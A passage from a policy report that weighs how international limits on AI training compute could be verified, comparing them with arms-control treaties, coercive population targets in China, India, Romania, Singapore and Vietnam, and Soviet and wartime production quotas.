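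The hotline would let one government tell the other, before anyone retaliated, that an AI system had acted by accident. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University questions how useful the existing military hotline is, because Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Chinese officers generally wait for their leaders to decide on a response, which can take days. Neither government has endorsed the proposals, which would not limit training or chips.

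People involved in these discussions disagree about whether to seek such limits yet. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants an agreement that would constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain America's. The analyst Paul Triolo would settle for agreed red lines on matters such as cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that even this is too ambitious for the next phase. A piece hosted by Tsinghua CISS argues for starting with misuse by criminals and terrorists, where the two governments' interests are most alike. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying a later agreement, without committing either country to a limit in advance.

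The governments may also lack the staff for anything larger. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither the United States nor China has the offices it needs to negotiate and carry out AI agreements. China has at least given the subject to its foreign ministry's arms control department, while responsibility in Washington is spread over several agencies.

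### How far behind China is

Trump said in September that America was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people put the lead at two years. He did not explain how he had measured it. ChinaTalk's estimate was six to seven months. In November Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in chips.

These figures are compatible because a company can copy the methods behind a leading model much faster than a country can build a chip industry. China Daily cites the success of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi K3 as evidence that American restrictions have failed. Anthropic emphasises compute, which it calls the most important ingredient of frontier models and in which democracies have a substantial lead.

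China might find a limit on capability easier to accept than a limit on compute, because it would freeze a much smaller gap. If governments froze each country's share of AI compute at its present level, China would have about a tenth of the world's total, even though its best models are only months behind.

People also draw opposite conclusions from a large lead over China. Alberto thinks China is so far behind that the West could slow down without losing its dominance. Trump sees the lead as a reason to keep American AI closed to China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said in September. A government that takes this view would have trouble accepting Chinese inspectors in its data centres, however much it wanted to inspect China's.

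### What inspectors would have to do

Koopmanschap and Barten divide checking a compute limit into three tasks. Inspectors have to keep declared chips within the rules, track new chips so that they end up at declared sites, and find any undeclared sites with enough chips to break the limit.

Inspectors would monitor declared chips on site, using tamper-proof cameras and measuring the chips' power use and network traffic. They could also rerun part of an operator's declared work and compare the results. If they were still unsure what the chips were doing, they could have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work however low the limit was, although it would cost more as it covered more sites. They consider only technical feasibility. Companies' trade secrets and governments' objections to foreign inspectors might prevent inspections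 long before technical problems did.

New chips are relatively easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC, which makes nearly all AI chips, also dominates the packaging that joins the processors to their memory. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to the data centre, and governments could halt production at any factory that refused to cooperate. Koopmanschap and Barten believe nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because it would be too large and complex.

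Since all of these companies are based in the United States or places friendly to it, Washington and its partners could start a registry without waiting for China. The registry's coverage would grow quickly, because if the world's stock of AI compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, about 85% of it in two years will be in chips that haven't been made yet. But the registry wouldn't cover the chips China makes for itself unless Chinese factories took part.

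### Why small sites are the weak point

Older chips are harder to find. Epoch AI had located the sites of only 15% of the 20.2 million AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, although it looked only for large sites and used public sources alone. The count of large data centres from November 2026, mentioned earlier, covers about a third of the likely stock by then.

Owners are easier to trace than locations. Epoch AI attributed 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to particular companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these and leave around a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster, though so many chips are unlikely to be in one place.

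Satellite images reliably show data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. In one test, a program that searched such images found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Large data centres need distinctive cooling equipment, while small ones look much like other commercial buildings and are far more numerous. A 2023 estimate put the worldwide number of data centres of all kinds at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

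This is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared sites to fail before the other two tasks. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But inspectors could not completely rule out that a government was hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to keep secret.

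How much this matters depends on the ceiling. The table shows how long sites of these two sizes would take to complete training runs of different sizes, at the speed assumed earlier for the MIRI draft.

| Size of training run | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.3 days | 5.6 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 231 days | 23 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 6.3 years | 231 days |

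Satellites could do much of the checking for a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, because a site too small for them to detect would need more than six years to exceed it. They could not do the same for MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

### Arms agreements that counted things

Governments faced this choice over nuclear testing in 1963, and they banned only the tests that other countries could detect from a distance. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. To check a ban on underground tests, the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union would allow no more than three, so the treaty left those tests out.

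The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is still in force and greatly reduced radioactive fallout, although France and China did not sign it and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. But it did not stop the development of nuclear weapons. The United States carried out about 700 more tests underground before it stopped in 1992. An AI treaty that banned only the largest training runs might last just as long, while companies kept improving their models with smaller runs.

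The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I) also relied on satellites for verification. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The United States could have 1,054 launchers on land and up to 710 on submarines, while the Soviet Union could have about 1,618 on land and up to 950 on submarines. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, which could detect silos and submarines but not the number of warheads inside a missile.

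Both countries then put more warheads on each missile. The United States fitted 550 of its silos with Minuteman III missiles, which carried three warheads instead of one. It also converted 31 submarines to carry 496 Poseidon missiles, each with about ten warheads. These 1,046 launchers could deliver about 6,600 warheads to separate targets, though their number had not changed. Better training methods would weaken a limit on operations or chips in much the same way.

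SALT II, signed in 1979 to succeed the five-year SALT I agreement, limited the number of warheads per missile. To avoid having to count the warheads on each missile, it assumed that every missile of a type either country had tested with several warheads carried several. An AI treaty could similarly assume that every cluster capable of a banned training run was carrying one out, unless inspectors had confirmed otherwise. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, and President Reagan abandoned its limits in 1986.

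Amodei cites the SALT arms-control agreements as a model for his speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Sinha objects that satellites can count missiles but can't measure the rate of self-improvement. From outside, a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. Checking compliance with a speed limit would therefore require people inside the companies. Amodei's embedded evaluators could do this in America, but China would have to accept something equivalent.

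The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows how a limit can fail because of the way it is divided among states, even when the limited objects are easy to count. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No ship could exceed 35,000 tons. Navies could see roughly what their rivals were building, because a battleship took years to build in a large shipyard.

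The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of cruisers to 10,000 tons but not their number, so the navies competed in cruisers until a further treaty in 1930. Japan's resentment was a more serious problem. The treaty held its battleship tonnage to 60% of America's or Britain's. Japan demanded equality, gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and was free of the limits two years later. In 1937 it began work on the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. A compute treaty that locked in America's present lead would give China a similar grievance and would leave it with a much smaller share, relative to America's, than Japan had.

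The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 is the closest of the four to a cap on chips. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The deal let it keep 6,104 and enrich with 5,060 of them for ten years. All had to be of its oldest and least productive type, which kept Iran from making up for fewer machines with better ones. The deal also limited how far Iran could enrich uranium and how much it could stockpile. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency monitored the whole supply chain, including uranium mines and the workshops that made centrifuge parts.

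The inspections of Iran's nuclear program worked while the 2015 deal lasted, and the International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In 2021 it ended the additional monitoring under the deal, and inspectors could no longer say how many centrifuges it had made.

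The deal was designed to leave time for a response. It lengthened the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. A compute treaty that let countries keep their chips would give much less warning. A country with a million H100-equivalents for running existing models could expel the inspectors and, if it had a training run ready, reach 10^26 FLOP in just over two days.

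## What happened when states set population targets

Arms treaties limit what governments own, but several governments have also set numerical targets for how many children their citizens should have. China, India, Singapore and Vietnam wanted fewer births, and Romania wanted more. Demographers measure the results by the fertility rate, the number of children the average woman would have if current birth rates lasted throughout her life. A rate of about 2.1 keeps a population stable in the long run.

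### China's fall in fertility before 1980

Mao Zedong suggested in 1957 that China should plan births as it planned the production of cloth and steel. White (2019), in *Policy Case Study*, dates the first national target to 1965, when Premier Zhou Enlai proposed cutting population growth to 1% a year by the end of the century. In 1971 the government set a much shorter-term target of cutting growth from 2.5% in 1970 to 1% in cities and 1.5% in the countryside by 1975. Local officials who already had quotas for grain and steel now received quotas for births as well.

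The campaign's slogan was "later, longer, fewer". Women in cities had to wait until 25 to marry and women in the countryside until 23. Couples had to leave at least four years between births, and could have up to two children in cities or three in the countryside.

*Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) shows that China began coercing people to have fewer children in the early 1970s, before the one-child policy. Officials kept records of women's contraception and menstrual cycles, and pressed women who became pregnant without permission to have abortions. They threatened to deny extra children the household registration that families needed for rations and schooling. In 1973 doctors inserted 13.95 million intrauterine devices, more than twice as many as two years earlier.

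China's fertility fell from almost six children per woman in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 at the end of the decade, one of the fastest declines in history. Whyte and colleagues attribute most of this decline to coercion. *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (Goodkind, 2017) attributes at least a third of it to later marriage. At least 70% of the decline between 1970 and the 2010s happened before the one-child policy began.

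### Song Jian's projections

Deng Xiaoping's government wanted output per person to reach $1,000 by the year 2000, a goal it later cut to $800. A smaller population would make the goal easier to reach. In 1979 a group of leading scientists announced that China could meet its economic goals only if its population stayed below 1.2 billion, and that this required a limit of one child per couple.

The most influential of them was Song Jian, a missile scientist. UCI School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) describes him as a Soviet-trained specialist in cybernetics, the control of machine systems, and a protégé of Mao's science adviser Qian Xuesen. His access to computers and senior politicians gave him an advantage over professional demographers. He also drew on *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome that used computer models to warn of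 disaster if the world's population and economy kept growing.

Song's group calculated that if Chinese women kept having three children each, there would be 4.3 billion Chinese by 2080. With three children per woman instead of the replacement rate of 2.1, each generation is about 1.4 times as large as the one before, so the population roughly quadruples in a century, or about four generations.

The arithmetic was much sounder than the assumption that fertility would stay at three for a hundred years. Fertility was already below three and had halved within a decade. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?*, add that the figure of three came from a 1975 survey, and that better data later put that year's fertility at about 3.6. Song and a co-author wrote in a footnote that the difference had no effect on the projection, but over four generations it would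 double the result.

Song's group also claimed that China's ideal population in about 2080 would be 700 million or less. To get there from almost a billion, women would have to average closer to one child than two.

The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has done most to explain how these calculations became policy. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), she argues that Song modified the Club of Rome's work "boldly and arbitrarily" between 1978 and 1980 and persuaded China's leaders that a one-child rule was the only solution. His work carried the prestige of defence science at a time when the leadership wanted its decisions to look scientific. The publisher's summary of her book *Just One Child* says the engineers' strategy "treated people like missiles". Her earlier article, *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (2003), traces the policy's core ideas to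 Western science, whereas American media had presented it as a product of communist repression.

Song probably did not originate the idea. Whyte and colleagues point out that the leadership was already considering a one-child limit in 1978, and that Chen Muhua, the official in charge of birth control, pushed hard for it. Powerful people already wanted the policy, and the projections made it look unavoidable.

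China's one-child limit was avoidable even by the government's own standard, which was to keep the population below 1.2 billion in 2000. The Chinese scholar Liang Zhongtang proposed a two-child limit with late marriage and wide spacing between births, and in 1985 Greenhalgh and the demographer John Bongaarts calculated that his plan could meet that target. Goodkind reports this but rejects Greenhalgh's view that scientists had manufactured the population crisis. He calculates that if China's fertility had fallen as slowly as India's, its population would have reached 3.3 billion by 2060.

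### Quotas for officials

The Chinese Communist Party announced the one-child policy to its members in an open letter in September 1980. The letter presented the limit as an emergency measure that would last about 30 years. It also discussed the fear that parents would kill or abandon baby girls, but the leadership initially discounted that fear.

The government passed birth quotas down to every city, county and village. Couples needed a permit to have a child, and women had regular examinations to detect unauthorised pregnancies. Parents who broke the rule could face fines or lose their jobs. City families mostly complied, partly because urban fertility had already fallen to about 1.5 by 1978. Rural families had much more to lose. They had no state pensions, and daughters usually joined their husbands' families, so parents without a son had nobody to support them in old age.

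Many villagers hid pregnancies or bribed officials, and some attacked the teams that came to perform abortions. The government responded with a sterilisation campaign in 1983, when doctors carried out 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions, and inserted 17.8 million IUDs. White reports that local officials were so anxious to meet their targets that they forced sterilisation on women who had long since finished having children and were already using effective contraception.

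From 1984 most rural couples whose first child was a girl could have a second. The national limit then averaged about 1.5 children per couple. Fertility fluctuated for the rest of the decade without falling much. The government had let people marry earlier again, which brought many first births forward, and the end of collective farming had weakened officials' control over villagers.

In 1991 the Chinese government made local officials personally responsible for meeting birth targets. Under the "one-veto rule", an official who missed the target could lose a promotion or a job, however well the local economy was doing. Officials therefore had strong reasons to enforce the limit harshly and to hide the births they failed to prevent. Fines rose to two or three times the average annual salary in many provinces. Some officials destroyed houses and crops, or detained elderly relatives until a couple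 paid or agreed to an abortion. By 1995 such abuses were causing enough unrest that the government banned seven of them by name. One was refusing to allow births that the local plan permitted, which officials had done to make sure they met their targets.

China's fertility rate fell from 2.2 births per woman in 1990 to about 1.6 in 2000, but the number of missing girls grew. In most populations, 103 to 106 boys are born for every 100 girls. China's censuses recorded 111 boys in 1990, 117 in 2000 and almost 118 in 2010, with ratios as high as 130 in some provinces. Some parents had killed or abandoned daughters in the 1980s, and foreign families later adopted about 120,000 children from Chinese orphanages. By the late 1990s, the main cause of the imbalance was sex-selective abortion, because almost every county had ultrasound machines that could show a fetus's sex.

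Scholars disagree about how much of China's sex imbalance the one-child policy caused. Other countries where parents prefer sons also had too few girls once ultrasound became available. But China's imbalance was unusually severe and long-lasting, and it was much worse among second and later births. Rural couples whose first child was a girl were allowed only one more child, so they had one legal chance to have a son.

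### The dispute over 400 million births

Chinese officials say that birth limits prevented 400 million births. The figure grew out of a study that the national birth planning commission sponsored in the late 1990s. The study drew a straight line through China's birth rates from 1950 to 1970 and extended it to 1998. It counted the gap between this line and the actual birth rate as births prevented, for a total of 338 million.

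In 2006 the commission's head raised the figure to 400 million, for the years from 1970 to 2005. At the time, demographers were calling for the one-child policy to end, and the commission's future was in doubt. Three years later, at the Copenhagen climate conference, one of the commission's vice ministers repeated the number but moved the starting date to 1980, which credited the one-child policy with everything the 1970s campaign had achieved.

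Whyte and colleagues call the claim "entirely bogus". Extending the trend line put China's birth rate without limits at 28 per thousand people in 1998. Whyte and colleagues checked this against 16 countries, including Brazil, South Korea and Thailand, that had birth rates similar to China's in 1970 and no compulsory limits. The average birth rate in these countries had fallen to 22 per thousand by 1998. China's economy grew faster than theirs, so its birth rate would probably have fallen even further. They did not offer their own estimate.

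Goodkind used the same 16 countries to calculate how China's population would have grown from 1970 if its fertility had followed their average, or had followed Vietnam's or India's.

| Fertility after 1970 | China's population in 2015 | Difference from actual |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 1,349 million | – |
| As in Vietnam | 1,711 million | 362 million |
| As in the 16 countries | 1,869 million | 520 million |
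| As in India | 2,289 million | 940 million |

He considers the Vietnamese and 16-country figures the most defensible. Both include the children and grandchildren that people who were never born would have had, so the difference keeps growing long after the limits end.

Goodkind then divided the 520 million between the two campaigns. On the 16-country path, China would have had 73 million more people in 1980. He calculated that, at China's actual birth rates, this extra group and its descendants would have numbered 122 million by 2015. He attributed those 122 million to the 1970s campaign and the other 397 million to the one-child period, which seemed to confirm the official claim. *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar* (Hvistendahl, 2017) reports that some demographers wanted the journal to withdraw the paper.

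Wang and colleagues repeated Goodkind's calculation and found that it implicitly assumes fertility would have jumped from 2.8 in 1979 to 4.6 in 1980 without the one-child policy. When they assumed a rebound to between 3.0 and 3.5, the policy's estimated effect fell to between 130 and 239 million. They also object that he compared the one-child policy with no limits at all, when China would more likely have continued its 1970s campaign.

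*Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China* (Gietel-Basten et al., 2019) compares China with a weighted average of other countries. It finds a large effect for the 1970s campaign but no statistically significant effect for the one-child policy. In *Formal comment on "Assessing the impact of the 'one-child policy' in China"*, Goodkind (2019) objects that South Korea, whose economy was growing exceptionally fast, made up three quarters of the comparison for the years before the one-child policy.

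He also defends the idea of a rebound, though to 4.0 rather than 4.6. Couples who had postponed children in the 1970s would have wanted to catch up. The end of collective farming removed both the officials who watched them and the collective's support in old age. Under the policy, doctors sterilised almost a quarter of Chinese women in the early 1980s, and he finds it implausible that the policy had no effect on births.

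Goodkind's best evidence is from the 1990s, when Chinese fertility fell to 1.5 births per woman at an income of about $2,900 per person. Thailand's income was more than three times as high when its fertility reached that level. Wang and colleagues reply that countries have reached 1.5 at incomes anywhere from $3,000 to $38,000, and that Thailand's fertility fell without any coercion in almost exactly the same way as China's.

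The two sides disagree more about the one-child policy than about the whole programme since 1970. Whyte and colleagues agree that coercion greatly reduced births in the 1970s. If the 16 countries are a fair guide, the programme's total effect could be several hundred million fewer people. The claim that the one-child policy alone prevented 400 million births is much weaker, because it requires a sudden rebound larger than Goodkind himself now defends.

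### China's reversal

Chinese fertility had been below replacement since the early 1990s, but the birth planning commission refused to accept the low figures in the 2000 census and warned that births might surge. In 2004 a group that included almost all of China's leading demographers proposed phasing out the one-child policy. The government began to do so only in late 2013, when it let couples have a second child if either partner was an only child. About 11 million couples became eligible, but by September 2015 only 1.7 million had applied.

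In October 2015 China's government announced a two-child limit for everyone from 2016. Births rose by about two million to 18.5 million in 2016, then fell to 15.2 million by 2018. India Today NE's *China scraps two-child policy as birth rates fall* reports that the government raised the limit to three in 2021. There were 10.6 million births that year and 7.92 million in 2025, according to Business Today's *China records 7.92 million births and 11.31 million deaths in 2025*. Caixin Global's *China's population decline accelerates as births hit modern era low in 2025* (2026) reports that the population shrank by 3.39 million in 2025, its fourth straight annual fall. Experts cited in AP's *China's population dips again as births drop to lowest rate since 1949* (2026) put fertility at about one child per woman.

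The Chinese government now spends heavily to encourage births. Since 2025 parents have received 3,600 yuan (about $530) a year for each child under three. By August 2026, more than 25 million children had benefited that year, according to Xinhua's *China fosters birth-friendly environment with better services* (2026). The last year of kindergarten is free. CNA's *China to build 'birth-friendly society', refine social security system* (2026) cites an estimate that the measures could cost 180 billion yuan in 2026.

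Other measures reverse the old ones almost exactly. In January 2026 the government put a 13% tax on contraceptives, which it had once distributed free. The Telegraph India's *China birthrate hits record low again despite aggressive push to boost fertility* (2026) reports that local officials are again tracking women's menstrual cycles and have issued guidelines to reduce abortions.

So far there is little sign of a recovery. Only 4.65 million couples married in the first nine months of 2026, the fewest in 18 years, according to Reuters' *China's marriage rate in third quarter tumbles to 18-year low* (2026), and few Chinese have children outside marriage. The high cost of raising children discourages young couples, and there are fewer potential mothers, partly because of the earlier limits. Goodkind thinks two decades of harsh enforcement led people to want small families, so lifting the limit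 came too late to change much.

### India's sterilisation targets

India began a national family planning programme in the early 1950s, and from the mid-1960s the central government gave the states yearly targets for sterilisations and IUDs. Coercion became widespread after June 1975, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency and suspended civil liberties. In April 1976 her government announced that it would cut the birth rate from 35 per thousand people to 25 by 1984. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, pressed the states to carry out as many sterilisations as possible.

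India's target for the year to March 1977 was 4.3 million sterilisations. Doctors performed about 8 million, mostly vasectomies, three times the previous year's total. Teachers and other public employees had to find a set number of people for sterilisation or lose pay. People sometimes needed a sterilisation certificate to get a loan, a licence or a house. In November 1976 police surrounded the village of Uttawar, near Delhi, and took hundreds of men away for sterilisation. An official inquiry later counted more than 1,700 deaths linked to the operations and more than 500 complaints that unmarried people had been sterilised.

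Gandhi called an election for March 1977 and lost. Her Congress party won none of the 85 seats in Uttar Pradesh, India's largest state, and both she and Sanjay lost their own. Voters had other grievances about the emergency, but the party did worst in the north, where the sterilisation campaign had been harshest. The next year doctors performed fewer than a million sterilisations. The birth rate was still about 34 per thousand in 1984, far above the target.

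Later governments kept the targets but avoided open force. Health workers still had to find a certain number of people for each method of contraception, and most of the people sterilised were now women. The workers often exaggerated their figures and neglected other care. In April 1996 India's central government abolished these targets nationwide, two years after a United Nations conference in Cairo had rejected programmes based on such targets, but some states continued to set them informally. In 2014 at least 13 women died after sterilisations at crowded camps in Chhattisgarh, where one surgeon had operated on 83 women in a few hours.

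India's fertility fell from more than five children per woman in the early 1970s to about two by 2020, mostly after the emergency and without a national limit on births.

### Romania's demand for more births

Romania's leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, wanted the population to grow from 19 million in 1966 to 30 million by 2000. Fertility had fallen to 1.9 children per woman, and abortion, legal since 1957, was the main method of birth control. In October 1966 his government issued Decree 770, which banned abortion for most women under 45 unless they already had four children. It also stopped importing contraceptives.

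Births almost doubled, from 274,000 in 1966 to 528,000 in 1967, and fertility rose to 3.7 children per woman. Hospitals, and later schools, struggled to cope. But people soon found illegal abortions or other ways to avoid pregnancy, and by 1983 the birth rate had fallen back to its 1966 level.

Ceaușescu responded with stricter enforcement. Doctors examined women at their workplaces to detect pregnancies, and police watched hospitals for signs of illegal abortions. Childless adults paid a special tax. In 1985 the government raised the number of children a woman needed to qualify for an abortion to five. Fertility rose only slightly, to between 2.2 and 2.4 children per woman in the late 1980s.

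About 10,000 women died from unsafe abortions in Romania while its abortion ban was in force. In 1989 the country had about 170 maternal deaths per 100,000 births, roughly twice as many as before the ban and far more than its neighbours. More than 80% of these deaths followed abortions. Parents also left children they could not support in state institutions, which held more than 100,000 children by the time the ban ended.

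A revolution overthrew Ceaușescu in December 1989, and the new government legalised abortion the day after his execution. Maternal deaths fell by about half within a year. Fertility also fell, to about 1.3 children per woman by the mid-1990s. Romania's 2021 census counted 19 million people, about as many as in 1966.

### Singapore and Vietnam

Singapore's government feared that rapid population growth would cause unemployment and overcrowding. It set up a family planning board in 1966 and began the "Stop at Two" campaign in 1972 to eventually end population growth. The campaign relied on persuasion and financial pressure. Hospitals charged more for each additional birth, mothers received no paid maternity leave after their second child, and later children had lower priority for good schools. Parents who chose sterilisation could gain priority for their children.

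Singapore's fertility rate had already fallen from 4.7 children per woman in 1965 to about three when "Stop at Two" began. It reached replacement level in 1975 and kept falling, to 1.4 in 1986. In 1984 the government tried to encourage graduates to have more children while paying poorer, less educated women to be sterilised. Voters disliked the plan, and the government soon dropped its most controversial part. In 1987 it adopted a new slogan for everyone, "Have three, or more if you can afford it", and began to offer tax rebates and childcare subsidies. Fertility rose to almost two in 1988, a favourable year in the Chinese zodiac, but soon fell again. It was 0.97 in 2023.

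Vietnam adopted a two-child limit in the late 1980s. Goodkind puts the typical fine for exceeding it at two to seven months' income, compared with two to seven years' in China. Party members also risked their careers. Fertility fell to about two children per woman by the early 2000s and 1.9 by 2024, with a much lower rate in Ho Chi Minh City. The government abolished the limit in June 2025 because it feared a shortage of workers and a rapidly ageing population.

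### Targets, coercion and late reversals

The leaders who set these targets mostly wanted richer or stronger countries. Village officials could not make a country prosperous, so their superiors judged them by counts of births, permits or sterilisations. In both China and India, officials therefore demanded operations on people who were unlikely to have more children anyway. Force was common wherever officials' pay or careers depended on these counts. Singapore's fertility fell below replacement without force, although Singapore was also richer and more urban than China or India.

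The long-run effect of the targets is hard to judge because fertility was falling in most of the world. The effect was clearest in Romania, where births doubled in a single year, but even there people had largely undone it by 1983.

The three Asian governments that set limits or campaigned for two children kept doing so long after fertility had reached replacement.

| Country | Fertility reached replacement | Government changed course | Recent fertility |
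|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1975 | 1987 | 0.97 (2023) |
| China | about 1991 | 2016 | about 1 (2025) |
| Vietnam | about 2001 | 2025 | 1.9 (2024) |

China delayed because its leaders feared a surge in births, local officials had hidden so many children that low birth figures were easy to dismiss, and the commission that advised on the policy depended on it for its existence. India and Romania abandoned their harshest measures much faster, after voters in India and a revolution in Romania removed the leaders responsible. China and Singapore have found it harder to persuade people to have more children than it was to punish them for having children, and neither has brought fertility back to replacement. It is too early to judge the effect of Vietnam's change.

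## What happened when states set quotas for resources

Governments have set quotas for goods, harvests and pollution as well as for births. The results range from one of history's worst famines to the recovery of the ozone layer.

### Soviet production targets

From 1928 the Soviet government ran industry through five-year plans, which ministries broke down into yearly targets for each factory. Most targets were for physical output, and managers produced whatever counted towards them. Factories made sheet glass too thick when the target was in tonnes and too thin when it was in square metres. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories made chandeliers needlessly heavy because their bonuses depended on weight.

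Managers also had reason to hide how much they could produce. *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, by Bain, Miller and colleagues, analyses a scheme in which a manager gets a fixed bonus for reaching the target and a further reward for exceeding it. But planners based the next target partly on the latest output, so exceeding one target could raise the next. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, describes this way of setting targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning.

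Suppose a manager earns 100 roubles for every tonne above the target, and planners add half of any excess to the next target. One extra tonne earns 100 roubles this year. If output then returns to normal, the higher target costs the manager 50 roubles next year, 25 the year after and 12.5 the year after that, until the whole reward is gone. Only the delay makes the extra tonne worth producing at all. In general,

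effective reward = b × r / (r + λ)

where b is the promised reward per tonne, r is the interest rate at which the manager discounts future income, and λ is the share of any excess that planners add to the next target. With r at 10% and λ at 50%, the promised 100 roubles are really worth about 17.

Planners raised output targets without supplying enough extra materials to meet them, according to the encyclopedia article *Ratchet Effect*. A factory that beat one year's plan was therefore less likely to earn its bonus the next year. Managers protected themselves by ordering more inputs than they needed and constantly asking for new investment, which made shortages worse for everyone else.

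Soviet plans increased the output of goods that planners counted. The Soviet Union made 4.3 million tonnes of steel in 1928 and 18.3 million in 1940, and by the 1980s it made about 150 million a year, more than any other country. By then its economy was growing by only about 2% a year, according to Western estimates, and shops were short of ordinary goods. A 1965 reform gave sales and profit more weight in judging factories, but ministries kept basing targets on past results. A 1987 law replaced many compulsory targets with state orders, and central planning ended when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

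### China's grain procurement

In the late 1950s the Chinese government took grain from the countryside to feed the cities, build up reserves and pay for imported machinery. Villagers ate in communal kitchens. The government had banned private grain stores and markets, and it stopped villagers from moving away, so they had little to live on except the grain officials left.

Grain production per person fell by about 15% in 1959, during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's 1958–61 campaign to industrialise China quickly. Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in the famine of 1959–61, most of them in the countryside.

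*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) shows that the poor harvest and high procurement do not by themselves explain the famine deaths. It calculates that in 1959 the villages kept enough grain for an average of 2,329 calories per person per day. People needed about 1,871 for heavy work and healthy child development, and about 804 to stay alive. Some villages must therefore have had far less than the average.

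During China's Great Leap famine, death rates were higher in the provinces that grew more grain per person, which was not true in normal years. Officials had exaggerated harvests, so Meng and colleagues also estimated each province's harvest from its weather, land and population, and found the same pattern. They found it across counties too, using the 1990 census to see how few people born around the famine years had survived.

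They attribute this to how the government procured grain. It decided in advance how much to take from each region, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions. The example below uses invented figures for two regions where the government plans to leave each person 200 kilograms of grain. All figures are in kilograms per person.

| | Productive region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
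| Expected harvest | 400 | 240 |
| Procurement, fixed in advance | 200 | 40 |
| Actual harvest, 15% lower | 340 | 204 |
| Left to eat | 140 | 164 |

The same 15% shortfall cuts the food supply by 30% in the productive region and by 18% in the poor one. If the government had taken its planned shares of the actual harvest, half in the first region and a sixth in the second, both would have kept 170 kilograms.

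Local officials could not easily get the amounts changed, because communication was poor and political tension made bad news hard to report. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for roughly 32–43% of the deaths, which leaves room for other causes, such as the movement of farm workers into industry and the zeal of some provincial leaders.

The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, when many of the victims were already dead. In 1961 it ended the famine by sending large amounts of grain to the villages. It used up 30 million tonnes of reserves and began to import more grain than it exported. Procurement fell from almost 30% of the harvest in 1960 to about 10% in 1965, and stayed between 6% and 19% for the next twenty years. The system otherwise changed little. Harvests per person later fell by 5–10% several times without causing another famine,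 probably in part because the government was taking much less grain.

### Metal in the Second World War

During the Second World War, the United States at first rationed materials by ranking contracts. A factory had to fill an order rated A-1 before one rated A-2. Officials did not want to be blamed for delays, so they gave the top rating to nearly everything, and the government had to add higher ratings, up to AAA. Even a top rating did not guarantee that a manufacturer could find steel.

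In November 1942 the War Production Board announced a different system, the Controlled Materials Plan, which divided up actual quantities. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) covered carbon and alloy steel, copper and aluminium in listed forms and shapes. It became compulsory in July 1943 and worked in several steps:

1. Agencies such as the Army and Navy told the board how much metal they needed.
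2. The board compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
3. The agencies cut their programmes to fit and divided the metal among their main contractors.
4. Each contractor passed part of its allotment to subcontractors as a numbered ration ticket, which a mill had to honour.

The scheme began with seven of these agencies and had fourteen by August 1943 (U.S. Naval Institute, 1943). For the last quarter of 1943 they asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, but the board expected a supply of only 15.4 million. It allotted about 85% of the request, which was still more than the expected supply, perhaps to keep pressure on the mills.

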